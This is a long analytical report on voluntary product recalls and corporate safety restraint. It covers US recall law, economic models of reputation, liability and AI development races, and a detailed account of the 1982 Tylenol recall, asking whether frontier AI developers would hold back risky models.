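# Firms that gave up revenue for safety, and whether frontier AI developers would do the same

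## What it means for a firm to give up revenue for safety

Companies sometimes stop selling a product, or never start, because it might hurt people. Often a regulator or a court forces them to, but sometimes they choose to give up the money. Lawyers and economists have studied these decisions mostly through product recalls, in which a maker takes back or repairs goods it has already sold. The subject now matters for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They earn money from systems that some of their own staff consider dangerous.

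One pessimistic argument is that firms sell profitable hazards whatever the warnings, so nobody should expect an AI developer to hold back a lucrative model. Oil companies, for example, sold leaded petrol for decades after public health scientists warned against it in the 1920s, and cigarette makers kept selling after studies in the 1950s tied smoking to lung cancer. This argument generalizes from past cases, so one way to test it is to look for counter-precedents, meaning past cases that count against it. The best known is Johnson & Johnson's 1982 recall of Tylenol. In 2020, several technology firms also stopped selling facial recognition to the police. The relevance of these cases to AI depends on why the firms acted.

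### Restraint and its forms

In this report, restraint means a firm's decision to pull, withhold or delay a product for safety, at a cost to itself, when the law did not require it. Motive is not part of the definition, so a drug maker that pulls a batch of pills purely to protect its brand shows restraint just as much as one that does so out of concern for the victims.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter definition. It counts cases in which an actor passed up substantial value from a technology, but only if the actor did so over downsides that would not directly affect it. The drug maker that protected its brand would not count. The looser definition is more useful for predicting what companies will do, because they also hold products back for selfish reasons. Those reasons last only as long as holding back serves the company's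 interests.

The most familiar way for a firm to give up revenue for safety is a recall after harm, in which it takes back goods already in shops and homes because people were hurt or a defect was found. A permanent exit goes further, because the firm drops the product and does not return with a repaired version. A firm can also refuse to sell to some buyers. AI developers do something similar with restricted release, which makes a model available only to chosen customers or partners, whereas general release opens it to any paying customer.

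A firm can also hold back before it has sold anything. It may delay selling a product that is ready or nearly ready. A product that a firm keeps from some or all buyers at that stage is a withheld product. The firm may also delay development, for instance by postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Outsiders find these early decisions harder to judge than a recall, which usually follows injuries or failures that can be counted. A firm that delays is acting on a forecast, and if the forecast was right and the delay worked, there is no harm to observe.

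### What "voluntary" means in an American recall

Companies and newspapers call most American recalls voluntary, which usually means only that no agency had formally ordered them. In many cases an agency had the power to order the recall.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers toys, appliances and thousands of other household goods. The U.S. Code requires a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to inform the commission immediately once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC defines "immediately" as within 24 hours, though a firm that is truly unsure may take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty applies even if nobody has been harmed, and a firm that fails to report risks civil or criminal penalties. If the commission finds a substantial hazard, it can order the firm to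 stop distribution, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund the product.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must normally offer a firm a hearing before it issues an order, and the firm can then challenge the order in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the commission therefore generally tries to negotiate first. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 1,000 defect investigations that were active between 2016 and 2019 and found that 131 led to voluntary corrective action. It also found that the commission had brought only six cases for mandatory recalls since 2010. Most of those cases took more than a year, and one took almost seven years. By the CPSC's own count, every recall it announced to consumers in 2009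 was voluntary.

Firms settle even though six cases in about a decade looks like a weak threat, and a firm that refused could apparently keep selling for years unless the commission won an injunction. In *Product Recalls*, the legal scholars Schwartz and Adler (1984) attributed this to the cost of enforcement proceedings, possible penalties, bad publicity and liability claims. Firms may also benefit from acting quickly. PPAI, a trade association for the promotional products business, tells its members that commission staff may skip the preliminary finding that a product is hazardous if the firm starts a consumer recall within 20 working days of its report. A "voluntary" recall of this kind therefore resembles an out-of-court settlement. It is also binding, since the commission warns that federal law forbids anyone to sell goods under a voluntary recall agreed with it.

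There is a little evidence on what happens when the threat weakens. Firms filed 201 hazard reports with the commission in 1979 and only 96 in 1982, before a partial recovery to 131. Schwartz and Adler suggest that businesses saw the budget and staff cuts after the 1980 election and judged that not reporting had become less risky. This could explain part of the decline, but the largest single drop, from 201 to 147, came in 1980, too early to be caused by cuts that followed an election in November.

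The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "voluntary" even more loosely. The FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022) defines a recall as the removal or correction of a product that the agency considers illegal and would act against, for example by seizing it. The FDA counts a recall as voluntary even when the firm is agreeing to the agency's request. It can require recalls of some products, including medical devices, biological products and foods. For foods, its staff manual has a form that notifies a firm of its "opportunity" to start a voluntary recall, and the next form in the FDA's list is an order to cease distribution. The FDA classes the removal of a legal product as a market withdrawal, along with routine stock rotation, so a drug or food company that showed restraint in the full sense would not appear in the recall figures.

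Carmakers have the least room for choice. Under the U.S. Code, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify owners and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under the U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, it must then fix the defect. The carmaker's discretion is in deciding whether a safety defect exists. NHTSA distinguishes recalls that makers start themselves from those that its investigations influence and those it obtains through the courts. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) reports that the agency influenced 123 of the 997 recalls in 2025, or 12 percent, and that these covered 15.8 million of the 31.3 million units recalled, or half. From 2005 to 2025, the average influenced recall covered about 141,000 units and the average uninfluenced one about 28,000. An agency with limited staff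 would go after the big problems first anyway, which alone could produce this gap, so the figures don't establish that carmakers act alone when a recall is cheap and wait for a push when it is expensive.

A better test comes from 1966 to 1974, when federal law required carmakers to tell buyers about safety defects but didn't specify who paid for repairs. The head of the highway agency testified that the industry had offered to repair about 90 percent of the 40 million vehicles recalled from 1966 to 1973. So firms mostly paid when they could have refused, although Congress had expected publicity to push them into it. General Motors refused to pay for repairs to more than 625,000 Corvairs with defective heaters. At $200 a car, repairing all of them would have cost about $125 million. As Schwartz and Adler recount, only 7.6 percent of owners brought their cars in, and the case helped persuade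 Congress to make free repairs compulsory.

A voluntary recall counts as restraint only to the extent that the firm went further or acted sooner than a regulator could have forced it to.

### Counting what the firm gave up

The reported cost of a recall can refer to very different quantities. Suppose a firm makes electric heaters and other appliances. It has annual sales of $1.2 billion, a tenth of them from heaters, and a stock market value of $1.5 billion. After several fires, it recalls 1,000,000 heaters priced at $60 each, of which 800,000 are in homes and 200,000 are unsold.

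Suppose 30 percent of owners claim a refund, which costs $14.4 million. Scrapping the unsold heaters, at a production cost of $30 each, adds $6 million, and notices and shipping add another $3.6 million. The heater is off the market for four months. The firm's shares fall 5 percent in a week when the market's movement predicted a 1 percent rise, so the abnormal return (the part of the change the market does not explain) is minus 6 percent. By the time the heater returns, rivals have taken some of the shelf space, and the firm's share of a $600 million market has fallen from 20 to 17 percent.

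| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Retail value of the goods | 1,000,000 × $60 | $60 million |
| Accounting charge | refunds, scrapped stock, notices | $24 million |
| Lost sales | 4 months × $10 million | $40 million of revenue, $20 million of profit |
| Lost market value | 6% of $1.5 billion | $90 million |
| Lost lead over rivals | 3% of $600 million | $18 million of revenue a year while it lasts |

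A journalist could truthfully report the recall's cost as $24 million or $90 million. Adding the rows together would count some losses twice, because the fall in the share price already reflects investors' guesses about the other losses. The retail value is the easiest number to find but usually the least informative, since many owners never respond to a recall. Even for cars, where the repair is free and the maker can find owners through registration records, NHTSA puts the average completion rate between 61.5 and 73.4 percent for recall years 2014 to 2024. GAO points out that owners of a cheap product may throw it away instead.

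The ideal measure would be the difference between what the firm earned and what it would have earned by carrying on, but none of the rows shows quite that. If the heater company would have faced $100 million in lawsuits by staying silent, the recall saved it money and was hardly a sacrifice. Part of the fall in the share price may also have been a reaction to the fires, and would have happened without a recall. For a company in a technology race, the lost lead can matter more than all the other losses, and may be easier to express in months than in dollars.

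### Six questions to ask of each case

The definition identifies firms that gave up revenue for safety. Judging whether another firm would do the same also requires knowing the circumstances, and six questions cover most of what matters.

1. **Was the harm visible and traceable to the product?** A heater fire leaves a burnt heater. Lung cancer appears decades after the first cigarette, and for years the makers could say that something else had caused it. If nobody can connect the injury to the product, buyers and courts have no reason to punish the seller.
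2. **What share of revenue was at stake?** The invented company put a tenth of its sales at risk. A firm with a single product would be risking its existence. Small stakes do not guarantee good behaviour, though: General Motors fought as far as a federal appeals court over a steering part in Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960, while arguing that few of the cars were still on the road.
3. **Was there an order or a threat of one?** The threat may be a law that does not exist yet. Carmakers began to improve their recall procedures in the mid-1960s, while Congress was holding hearings on car safety.
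4. **Was there a substitute or a way back to market?** A firm that can return in four months with a safer heater gives up four months of sales. With no fix in sight, it gives up the whole business.
5. **What did rivals do?** If they carried on selling, the firm lost customers and the public may have been no safer. If they all stopped together, nobody lost ground.
6. **Who decided, and how long did it last?** A decision by one chief executive may not outlive that person's time in the job. And a pause that ends in two weeks is weak evidence about what the firm would do for two years.

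### Which cases leave a record

The best-known cases make restraint look more profitable than it probably is, because business schools teach recalls that ended well for the company. A firm that pulled its main product and went bankrupt makes a poor teaching example, so it tends to be left out of the literature.

Restraint that nobody announced is missing too. Before 1966 carmakers ran what critics later called silent recalls, telling dealers how to repair a defect without telling the owners. American makers carried out 426 recalls between 1960 and 1966, covering 8.7 million cars, or 18.5 percent of those built in the period. Schwartz and Adler could cite that count because a Senate subcommittee had held hearings. Today the CPSC may publish a firm's hazard report only in a few circumstances, such as a formal complaint, a settlement or the firm's consent, and many reports lead to no corrective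 action. A product that a company killed after an internal safety review may leave no trace outside the company. Likewise, researchers have studied abandoned AI projects much less than systems that reached users.

So the record overstates how profitable restraint is and understates how often it happens, though nobody can say by how much. The pessimists' examples have the same weakness, since leaded petrol and cigarettes are famous because the harm was enormous and the companies kept selling them. A few examples of restraint can refute the claim that firms never give up revenue for safety, but they can't show how often firms do so.

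## When holding back pays: models of reputation, liability and competition

Economic theory usually assumes that a firm wants only profit. Such a firm will still hold back a dangerous product if selling it would cost more than it brings in. The cost may come from lost customer trust, court judgments, or a law passed in response to an accident. Competition usually makes delay more expensive. Economists have built small formal models of all these pressures. The models are useful mainly for showing what must be true for restraint to be profitable.

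### Repeat customers

A buyer who can't judge a product before buying it has to trust the seller. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when that trust is justified if no court will enforce the seller's promises. In their model, buyers can check that a product meets some minimum quality, but they can judge quality above that minimum only by using the product. A firm can therefore make a cheaper, lower-quality version and charge the price of a better one. After one round of purchases, the buyers find out, tell each other, and never trust that firm again. When the model is applied to safety, the lower-quality version is a product the firm knows is dangerous.

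Suppose that an honest firm earns a profit of *π* in every period, that the interest rate is *r*, and that cheating once would add *g* to this period's profit. The cheat then loses *π* in every later period, a stream worth *π*/*r*. Honesty pays if

*g* < *π* / *r*

Klein and Leffler express the same condition as a ratio. The one-period profit from cheating, divided by the one-period profit from honesty, must be less than (1 + *r*)/*r*, where *r* is the interest rate. At a rate of 10 percent, a firm that earns $10 million a year honestly has future profits worth $100 million today, so it cheats only if it would gain more than $100 million extra by doing so. Those future profits, which depend on buyers' trust, are the firm's reputational capital.

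By this condition, every firm cheats under perfect competition, because price only just covers cost and *π* is zero. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than minimum quality. Trust therefore requires a price premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour. The premium attracts new firms, but they can't win customers by undercutting it, because buyers would take a lower price as a sign of bad quality. They compete instead by spending on advertising, signs and smart shops. This spending uses up the excess profit and works like collateral, because what it buys would be worth little to a firm that had lost its good name.

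The mechanism is weaker for goods that people rarely replace, because a "period" in the model is the time between purchases, and the interest rate over a long period is much higher. At 5 percent a year, future profit is worth 20 times one round's profit if customers buy annually, but only about 1.6 times if they buy once a decade. Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers always identify a firm that cheats. If buyers trace the harm to the firm only with probability *d*, and otherwise keep buying, the right-hand side of the condition shrinks to *dπ*/*r*. With a one in ten chance of being traced, the firm above would cheat for any gain over $10 million.

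The firm also won't stay honest if everyone knows when it will close. In its last period it has no later sales to protect, so it cheats however large the premium. Buyers expect that and pay only for minimum quality, which makes the period before effectively the last one, and so on back to the start. If nobody knows the closing date, the premium can still keep the firm honest. A company close to bankruptcy is presumably among the most likely to cheat. A company with many trusted brands is among the least likely, because buyers who catch a cheat in this model also stop buying its other products, unless they can inspect them first.

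### Liability after the sale

Reputation protects future buyers better than existing owners, because the firm already has the owners' money. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) describes a firm that privately learns, after the sale, how much harm each unit will do. If the firm faces no liability, it stays silent, even though its customers would stop using the product if it warned them. That result leaves out later sales, which *A Theory of Voluntary Recalls and Product Liability* (Welling, 1990) includes. According to Spier's summary in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2011), long-lived firms in Welling's model may disclose a defect voluntarily because a reputation for candour raises future sales.

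Liability gives the firm a reason to act even if it never expects to see the customer again, but its response depends on the liability rule. For a heater that is worth $60 to its owner and costs the maker $5 to warn about, Daughety and Reinganum's model imposes a duty to warn when the expected harm per heater exceeds $65. A firm that warns is then free of liability. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for all injuries regardless of fault, an owner who expects full compensation has no reason to stop using the heater after a warning, so the firm has to buy it back for $60 to stop its use. The firm does this once the expected harm plus both sides' legal costs exceed $65. If each side would spend $10 on lawyers, the threshold for expected harm falls to $45.

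In Spier's model, owners value the product differently, which is more realistic. The maker knows the expected harm but not what the heater is worth to each owner, and it chooses whether to pay the fixed cost of a recall and what refund to offer. Suppose that valuations are spread evenly between $20 and $120, and that each heater left in use will cost the maker $100 in damages on average. A refund of $100 would bring back the 80 percent of heaters whose owners value them at less than the expected harm. But the maker does best by offering $60, which brings back 40 percent, because it would also have to pay any higher refund to everyone who would have accepted $60. Before the fixed cost, the $60 refund saves the maker $16 per heater sold, while a $100 refund would be worth $32 per heater to the maker and the owners together. The maker therefore skips the recall if the fixed cost is more than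 $16 per heater, even when a recall would benefit the two groups overall. Spier finds more generally that liable firms recall too rarely and offer too little.

The cost of reaching owners seems to matter a lot in practice. Spier recounts that the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned in 2000 that two customers could not turn off the gas on their portable grills, though nobody had been hurt. The company found the nearly 1,000 buyers with the help of credit card records, offered each a $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate, and got back all but two grills. After almost forty people had died, the BernzOMatic Company offered $250 for gas heaters that had sold for $35, but over 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters apparently stayed in use.

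Courts also have to decide whether a firm is liable to owners who ignore a recall. *Product Recall and Liability* (Hua, 2011) models a firm that learns after the sale that its product may do harm, then chooses whether to recall it and how much of the owners' return costs to cover. If the firm's liability is the same with or without a recall, it may recall too seldom or pay owners too little. Freeing the firm from liability after a recall gives it more reason to recall, but also leads more owners to send the product back, which makes the recall more expensive. Hua finds that this rule may or may not lead to more recalls.

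All of this assumes that the firm pays damages in full. *A Model of Product Recalls with Asymmetric Information* (Marino, 1997) instead assumes that the firm pays too little, and gives a regulator the power to compel a recall. The firm privately knows how well it can make a safe product and chooses how safe to make it, while the regulator designs the recall procedure. As Spier describes it, the threat of an audit and a forced recall pushes the firm towards a safer design. In Spier's own model, voluntary recalls can have the opposite effect, because a firm that can buy back unsafe products later has less reason to make them safe before the sale.

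More liability doesn't always produce more recalls. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) models a manufacturer that receives an early, private hint that its product may be harmful. It can recall the product, pay for better research, or carry on. A recall ends the liability from future sales, but it also publicly admits that the product may be harmful, so past customers who had never connected their illness with it may now sue. Heavier liability makes the firm more afraid of this admission, so it recalls too late and too seldom. It also does too little research, because it has less use for the results. By Ben-Shahar's account, nobody had sued over Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol before its recall, and close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year.

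Spier and Ben-Shahar reach seemingly opposite conclusions mainly because they differ over whether the victims would have sued without a recall. In Spier's model, the firm pays for every injury whether or not it recalls the product, so it gains by preventing injuries. In Ben-Shahar's, the firm may escape many claims by keeping quiet. Liability should therefore encourage early recalls when injuries are easy to trace. But heart attacks are hard to trace to a drug, so the maker of a drug that may cause them could prefer not to find out whether it does. Ben-Shahar proposes reducing the liability that follows a recall, which would be hard to defend to the victims.

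### Harm beyond what the firm can pay

Liability also stops working when the harm exceeds what the firm owns. A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes, so that damages beyond its assets don't deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a loss of $100,000. For that person, liability for $100,000 is no worse than liability for $30,000. In Shavell's model, an uninsured firm that cares only about its expected wealth and is liable for every accident in effect chooses the level of care that minimizes

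cost of care + probability of an accident × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

A firm with low enough assets takes no care. Its care rises with its assets until it can pay for the full harm. The cap also leads firms to enter businesses they should stay out of. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. If the harm were $2 billion and the chance of an accident one in a thousand, the plant would impose an expected loss of $2 million on others, but the utility's expected penalty would be only $100,000.

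In Shavell's model, the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that took proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes the penalty less likely. This result assumes that care takes effort rather than money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence.

Insurance could in principle restore the missing incentive, because an insurer that could observe the firm's care would set the premium according to the risk. But the firm has little reason to buy it. The person with $30,000 who insured against the full $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that legally requiring either insurance or a minimum level of assets can improve decisions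 but may shut out firms with few assets. It also finds that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to be careful if the insurer can't observe care.

Reputation does not fill this gap, because reputational losses are capped in the same way. Lost customers and court judgments together can cost a company's owners no more than the company is worth. If an accident destroys the firm, its owners lose the same amount whether the damage to everyone else is ten times the firm's value or a thousand times.

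### Heading off a law

A firm may also hold back to prevent a law that would cost it more. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for industrial pollution. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay to organize a political campaign, and if they do, both sides lobby over a compulsory standard. Firms can prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that the remaining benefit of a law wouldn't justify the cost of fighting for it. The less it costs consumers to organize, the more firms have to clean up. The paper also reports that toxic chemical releases fell more in American states with higher membership of conservation groups, which it used as a measure of the political threat.

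A firm that restrains itself to avoid a law will do less than the law would have required, since otherwise it would gain nothing by avoiding it. It should also ease its restraint when the law becomes less likely. If a strict law is certain to pass anyway, the firm has little reason to hold back on this account, although it might still want to shape the law's details. And if one firm's restraint prevents regulation of the whole industry, its rivals benefit without restraining themselves, so each firm would rather another did it.

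### Rivals

Competition can make products safer. Daughety and Reinganum model firms that invest in safer designs before they sell, in a market where buyers can see how safe each product is. A firm that makes its product safer takes customers from its rivals, and this "business-stealing" effect is stronger when the products are more alike. But in a more crowded market, each firm expects to sell fewer units over which to recover the cost of a safer design. In their model, adding firms while keeping the products equally similar makes each product less safe. The benefit of competition also depends on buyers who see the danger and would suffer from it themselves, so safety is a much weaker selling point for a product that mostly endangers bystanders.

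The outlook is worse when safety takes time and the prize goes to whoever finishes first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

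Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. That gives it a victory that is safe with probability *s* − *Δ*, in place of a rival's victory that is safe with probability *s* but worth only 1 − *e*. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es* > *Δ*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to

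*s* = *Δ* / *e*

In this model, the leading team can raise its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (or to 1, if that is smaller) before it provokes a challenge. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, which has a value of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8. More teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks. More surprisingly, the risk also increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

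These results come from a very simplified race with one winner, no customers and no courts, in which caution only slows a team down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI, describes something closer to an ordinary industry. It argues that customers, liability and regulation all give AI developers reasons to make safe products, but that competition to be first can still lead them to invest too little in safety. Developers who would all prefer a slower pace then face a collective action problem. They are more likely to solve it if they trust each other, if they share the gains from caution, if rushing would hurt them all, and if a developer would lose little by holding back alone and gain little by rushing alone. A developer can change some of these conditions itself, for example by letting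 outsiders check what it does.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. A company worth $10 billion has a product ready to sell. Six more months of testing would cost it $50 million in profit and would make an accident less likely. The company waits if

profit lost by waiting < fall in accident probability × the part of the harm it would pay itself

Suppose first that an accident would do $4 billion of harm, that the company would have to pay for all of it, and that testing cuts the chance of an accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. Waiting to test saves the company an expected 2 percent of $4 billion, or $80 million, so it waits.

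Suppose instead that the danger is a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, and that testing cuts its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm avoided is $1 billion, more than twelve times as much as before. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it is worth, so waiting saves it just $10 million, and it sells without waiting. The owners still care about the company's survival, and if testing cut the risk by 2 percentage points, it would be worth $200 million to them and they would wait. But they would refuse a delay that cost the company $300 million, even though the testing would avoid $20 billion of expected harm.

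In the final example, an accident would again cost $4 billion, but there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will sell an untested version to the same customers during the delay. That would cost the company a further $200 million in business. The expected cost of waiting is now $50 million plus 80 percent of $200 million, or $210 million, so the company sells without waiting.

| Case | Profit lost by waiting | Saving to the company | Expected harm avoided for everyone | Decision |
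|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained harm | $50 million | $80 million | $80 million | Waits |
| Harm larger than the company | $50 million | $10 million | $1 billion | Sells |
| Contained harm, rival likely to sell | $210 million | $80 million | $16 million | Sells |

The rival also makes waiting less useful. There is an 80 percent chance that customers get an untested product anyway, so the expected harm avoided drops from $80 million to $16 million. This makes "someone else would do it anyway" a better argument than it may sound, if the 80 percent is right. The company would wait if it put the chance of a rival selling below 15 percent, and it has an obvious motive to believe that the chance is higher. It might also hope to win the customers back if the rival's product caused an accident. But the chance of that is only 2.4 percent, so winning them back would have to be worth about $5.4 billion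 to change the decision.

### Predictions, and what the models leave open

If these models are roughly right, firms should hold back most readily when an injury can easily be traced to the product, when they have other trusted products to protect, and when they can return to the market soon. Firms near bankruptcy should hold back least. Restraint meant to forestall a law should appear while legislators are paying attention and fade afterwards. In a race, a firm with a comfortable lead should be more cautious than one with a rival close behind, and a pause should last longer if rivals pause too. The judgment-proof problem implies that firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for will take only as much care as the threat to their own survival justifies.

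Some of these predictions fit more than one explanation. Harm that can be traced to a firm increases both reputational and legal pressure, so either could explain a quick recall after a well-publicized injury. Cases where only one pressure is present are better tests, such as a firm that customers could punish but victims could not sue. Share prices offer another test, because if investors expect a loss of trust, the firm's market value should fall by more than the direct cost of the recall.

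The models can't be used to work out how large any of the quantities are. The reputation condition holds for some values of *d* and fails for others, and no theory determines the value for a particular drug or AI model. This also makes the reputation account hard to refute after the fact. If a firm gives up a lot of money, an economist can always say that its reputation must have been worth more.

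The models also don't show that managers reason this way. Klein and Leffler assume that managers maximize wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake. Real managers may refuse to sell something because they think it would be wrong, or keep selling it because they can't bear to believe a warning about it. Even a manager who wanted to make this calculation would need to know how much six months of testing reduces the chance of an accident, and for a new technology that number may be little more than a guess.

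## The 1982 Tylenol recall

In the autumn of 1982, somebody in the Chicago area put cyanide into capsules of Extra-Strength Tylenol, and seven people died. Tylenol was the best-selling painkiller in the United States. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary McNeil Consumer Products made it, recalled every Tylenol capsule in the country. Within two months, its managers had talked to reporters at length about the recall, and few companies have explained a decision to pull a product as fully. Business schools have taught the case ever since as a model of corporate ethics, but the company took five days to decide on the recall, and by then many shops had stopped selling the capsules.

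### From one lot to 31 million bottles

Mary Kellerman, 12, died on the morning of Wednesday, 29 September. Adam Janus died a few hours later, and his brother and sister-in-law died soon after him. By the next morning, the Cook County medical examiner's office had found cyanide in the Tylenol capsules. According to a Chicago Tribune investigation that Windy City Word republished, the deputy chief medical examiner, Edmund Donoghue, called McNeil before he warned the public. The executives asked whether he had to name Tylenol and whether it was a little premature. He asked if they could suggest something better, and when they couldn't, he named Tylenol in the warning.

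That afternoon the company recalled lot MC2880 (The Caucus Blog, 2019), which contained more than 93,000 bottles. Early on Friday, it learned that another victim's capsules came from McNeil's plant in Texas, whereas the first poisoned bottles came from Pennsylvania. Someone was unlikely to have poisoned the drug at both plants, so the poisoner must have tampered with bottles in Chicago (Moore, 1982). The company added 171,000 bottles to the recall. Recalling by lot made little sense after that, because a poisoner working in shops could pick up a bottle from any lot.

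On Friday the FDA advised consumers to avoid the capsules, and that evening police found the seventh victim. On Saturday Chicago's mayor, Jane Byrne, banned the sale of all Tylenol products in the city. By Sunday Extra-Strength Tylenol commercials had gone off the air across the country, according to the ABC radio bulletin in Past Daily's *October 3, 1982*. On Monday James Burke, the chairman of Johnson & Johnson, went to Washington to discuss a wider recall with the FBI and the FDA.

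The company recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide on 5 October. Ultimate70s' *Tuesday October 5, 1982* (1982), which reproduces a New York Times summary, links the recall to reports that a Californian had fallen ill after taking capsules laced with strychnine. The company also halted production and offered customers tablets in exchange for their capsules.

Investigators identified eight poisoned bottles. Five had killed people, and three turned up later. One of the three was returned to a supermarket on Chicago's North Side, and a woman in the suburb of Wheaton handed another to the police. So the national recall probably removed very little cyanide from the shelves. It was valuable because it reassured customers and protected them from copycats, and after the California report nobody could know how many copycats there would be.

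### The two figures of $100 million

Writers often say that the recall cost $100 million, but they use the number for two different things. Moore reported that the 31 million bottles had a retail value of over $100 million, and that the company separately estimated the cost of the recall at $100 million before tax. Most of that went on buying bottles back from shops and customers and shipping them to disposal points. Burke gave the same cost to Behof (1982) of the Chicago Sun-Times, who added that the company took a $50 million after-tax charge against its third-quarter earnings. The federal corporate tax rate was then 46 percent, so $100 million before tax would be about $54 million after it, which is close to the reported charge.

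The recall therefore cost the company about $100 million before tax, and the figure's similarity to the retail value is a coincidence. Later writers have confused the two. Retro Report gives only the retail value, and EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol* puts the cost at $240 million without a breakdown. The number of bottles is also uncertain. Behof reported that the charge covered 22 million bottles, perhaps because the company didn't expect to get the rest back.

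The recall was only part of the loss. Sales of Tylenol products fell by 80 percent at first. Securities analysts expected the nonprescription line to lose 70 percent of its fourth-quarter sales, which would normally have been a little over $100 million. Burke thought free replacements and discount coupons might cost another $30 million to $40 million. Johnson & Johnson later tried to recover the cost of the recall from its liability insurers, but a federal judge ruled against it. The company had once held recall insurance but let it expire because of the price (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

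### What the company risked and what it won back

Tylenol accounted for 17 percent of Johnson & Johnson's net income in 1981, according to Fortune (2024). It made up only about 7 percent of sales, so it was far more profitable than the company's average product. Before the poisonings, Tylenol held an estimated 35 to 37 percent of the painkiller market. Its share then fell to about 7 percent.

On 11 November the company presented a new package with glued box flaps, a plastic seal around the cap and a foil seal over the mouth of the bottle. The first packages reached shops about ten weeks after the recall, according to TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983). Johnson & Johnson distributed 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each, and its sales staff made a million visits to doctors and pharmacists to win back their recommendations. A year after the recall, Tylenol had nearly 29 percent of the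 market, more than 80 percent of its old share.

Many outsiders had not expected this. Jerry Della Femina, a well-known advertising executive, predicted that the Tylenol name would disappear within a year. The company's managers were more hopeful. One told Moore that Tylenol would lead the market even if it won back only half its customers. The managers had expected sales of about $500 million in 1983, so half would have been $250 million a year. Compared with that, the recall's after-tax cost of $50 million looks like a reasonable price for keeping the brand alive, if the recall helped bring customers back.

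### The advice from Washington

Burke told Moore that on Monday the FBI feared a recall would let the poisoner feel he had beaten a major corporation, and the FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. Moore also reported that the FDA agreed to the recall on Tuesday, after the strychnine case. The usual account, which seems to come from Burke himself, is that he ordered the recall against the advice of both agencies. When TIME retold the story a year later, it left out the FDA's change of mind and said Burke had "prevailed" over the government.

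The Tribune gives nearly the opposite account, in which the FDA was pushing for a nationwide recall of Extra-Strength capsules while Johnson & Johnson's executives were still debating what to do. Neither account comes with a supporting document. Both could be partly true if FDA officials disagreed with each other, or wanted a recall but not that day. In a letter to the health secretary that November, Johnson & Johnson (1982) thanked the FDA for helping everyone to move quickly. The letter is weak evidence for either account, because the company was working with the agency on new packaging rules and had good reason to be polite.

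Nobody appears to have contradicted Burke about the FBI, but the popular story makes him look braver than the evidence supports. Even in his version, the FDA's resistance lasted about a day, and the agency had already told the public not to take the capsules.

### Pressure from shops, officials and customers

No federal agency had ordered a national recall, so the recall counts as restraint in the sense used here, but the company was under heavy pressure. Tyrone Fahner, the Illinois attorney general, told people to stop using Tylenol. When Burke called to offer help, Fahner asked him to take all his product off the shelves, and Burke agreed after a few days. When Byrne announced her ban in Chicago, the company was willing to have Extra-Strength capsules removed. It opposed removing every Tylenol product, partly because hospitals relied on a prescription version with codeine, but Byrne refused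 to compromise.

Two large store chains, Jewel and Walgreen, had also acted, withdrawing all their bottles. By Friday, according to TIME's *Poison Madness in the Midwest*, people could hardly find Extra-Strength Tylenol around Chicago or in many other places.

The recall was a smaller sacrifice than it first appears. The company gave up only the revenue it would have earned by leaving the capsules on sale, which was much less than normal because customers were frightened and shelves were empty. It did choose to pay to buy the bottles back, including millions in places where no official had banned them. Shops might have returned many of those bottles eventually, in which case the company mainly paid earlier and more willingly than it had to.

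### The Credo

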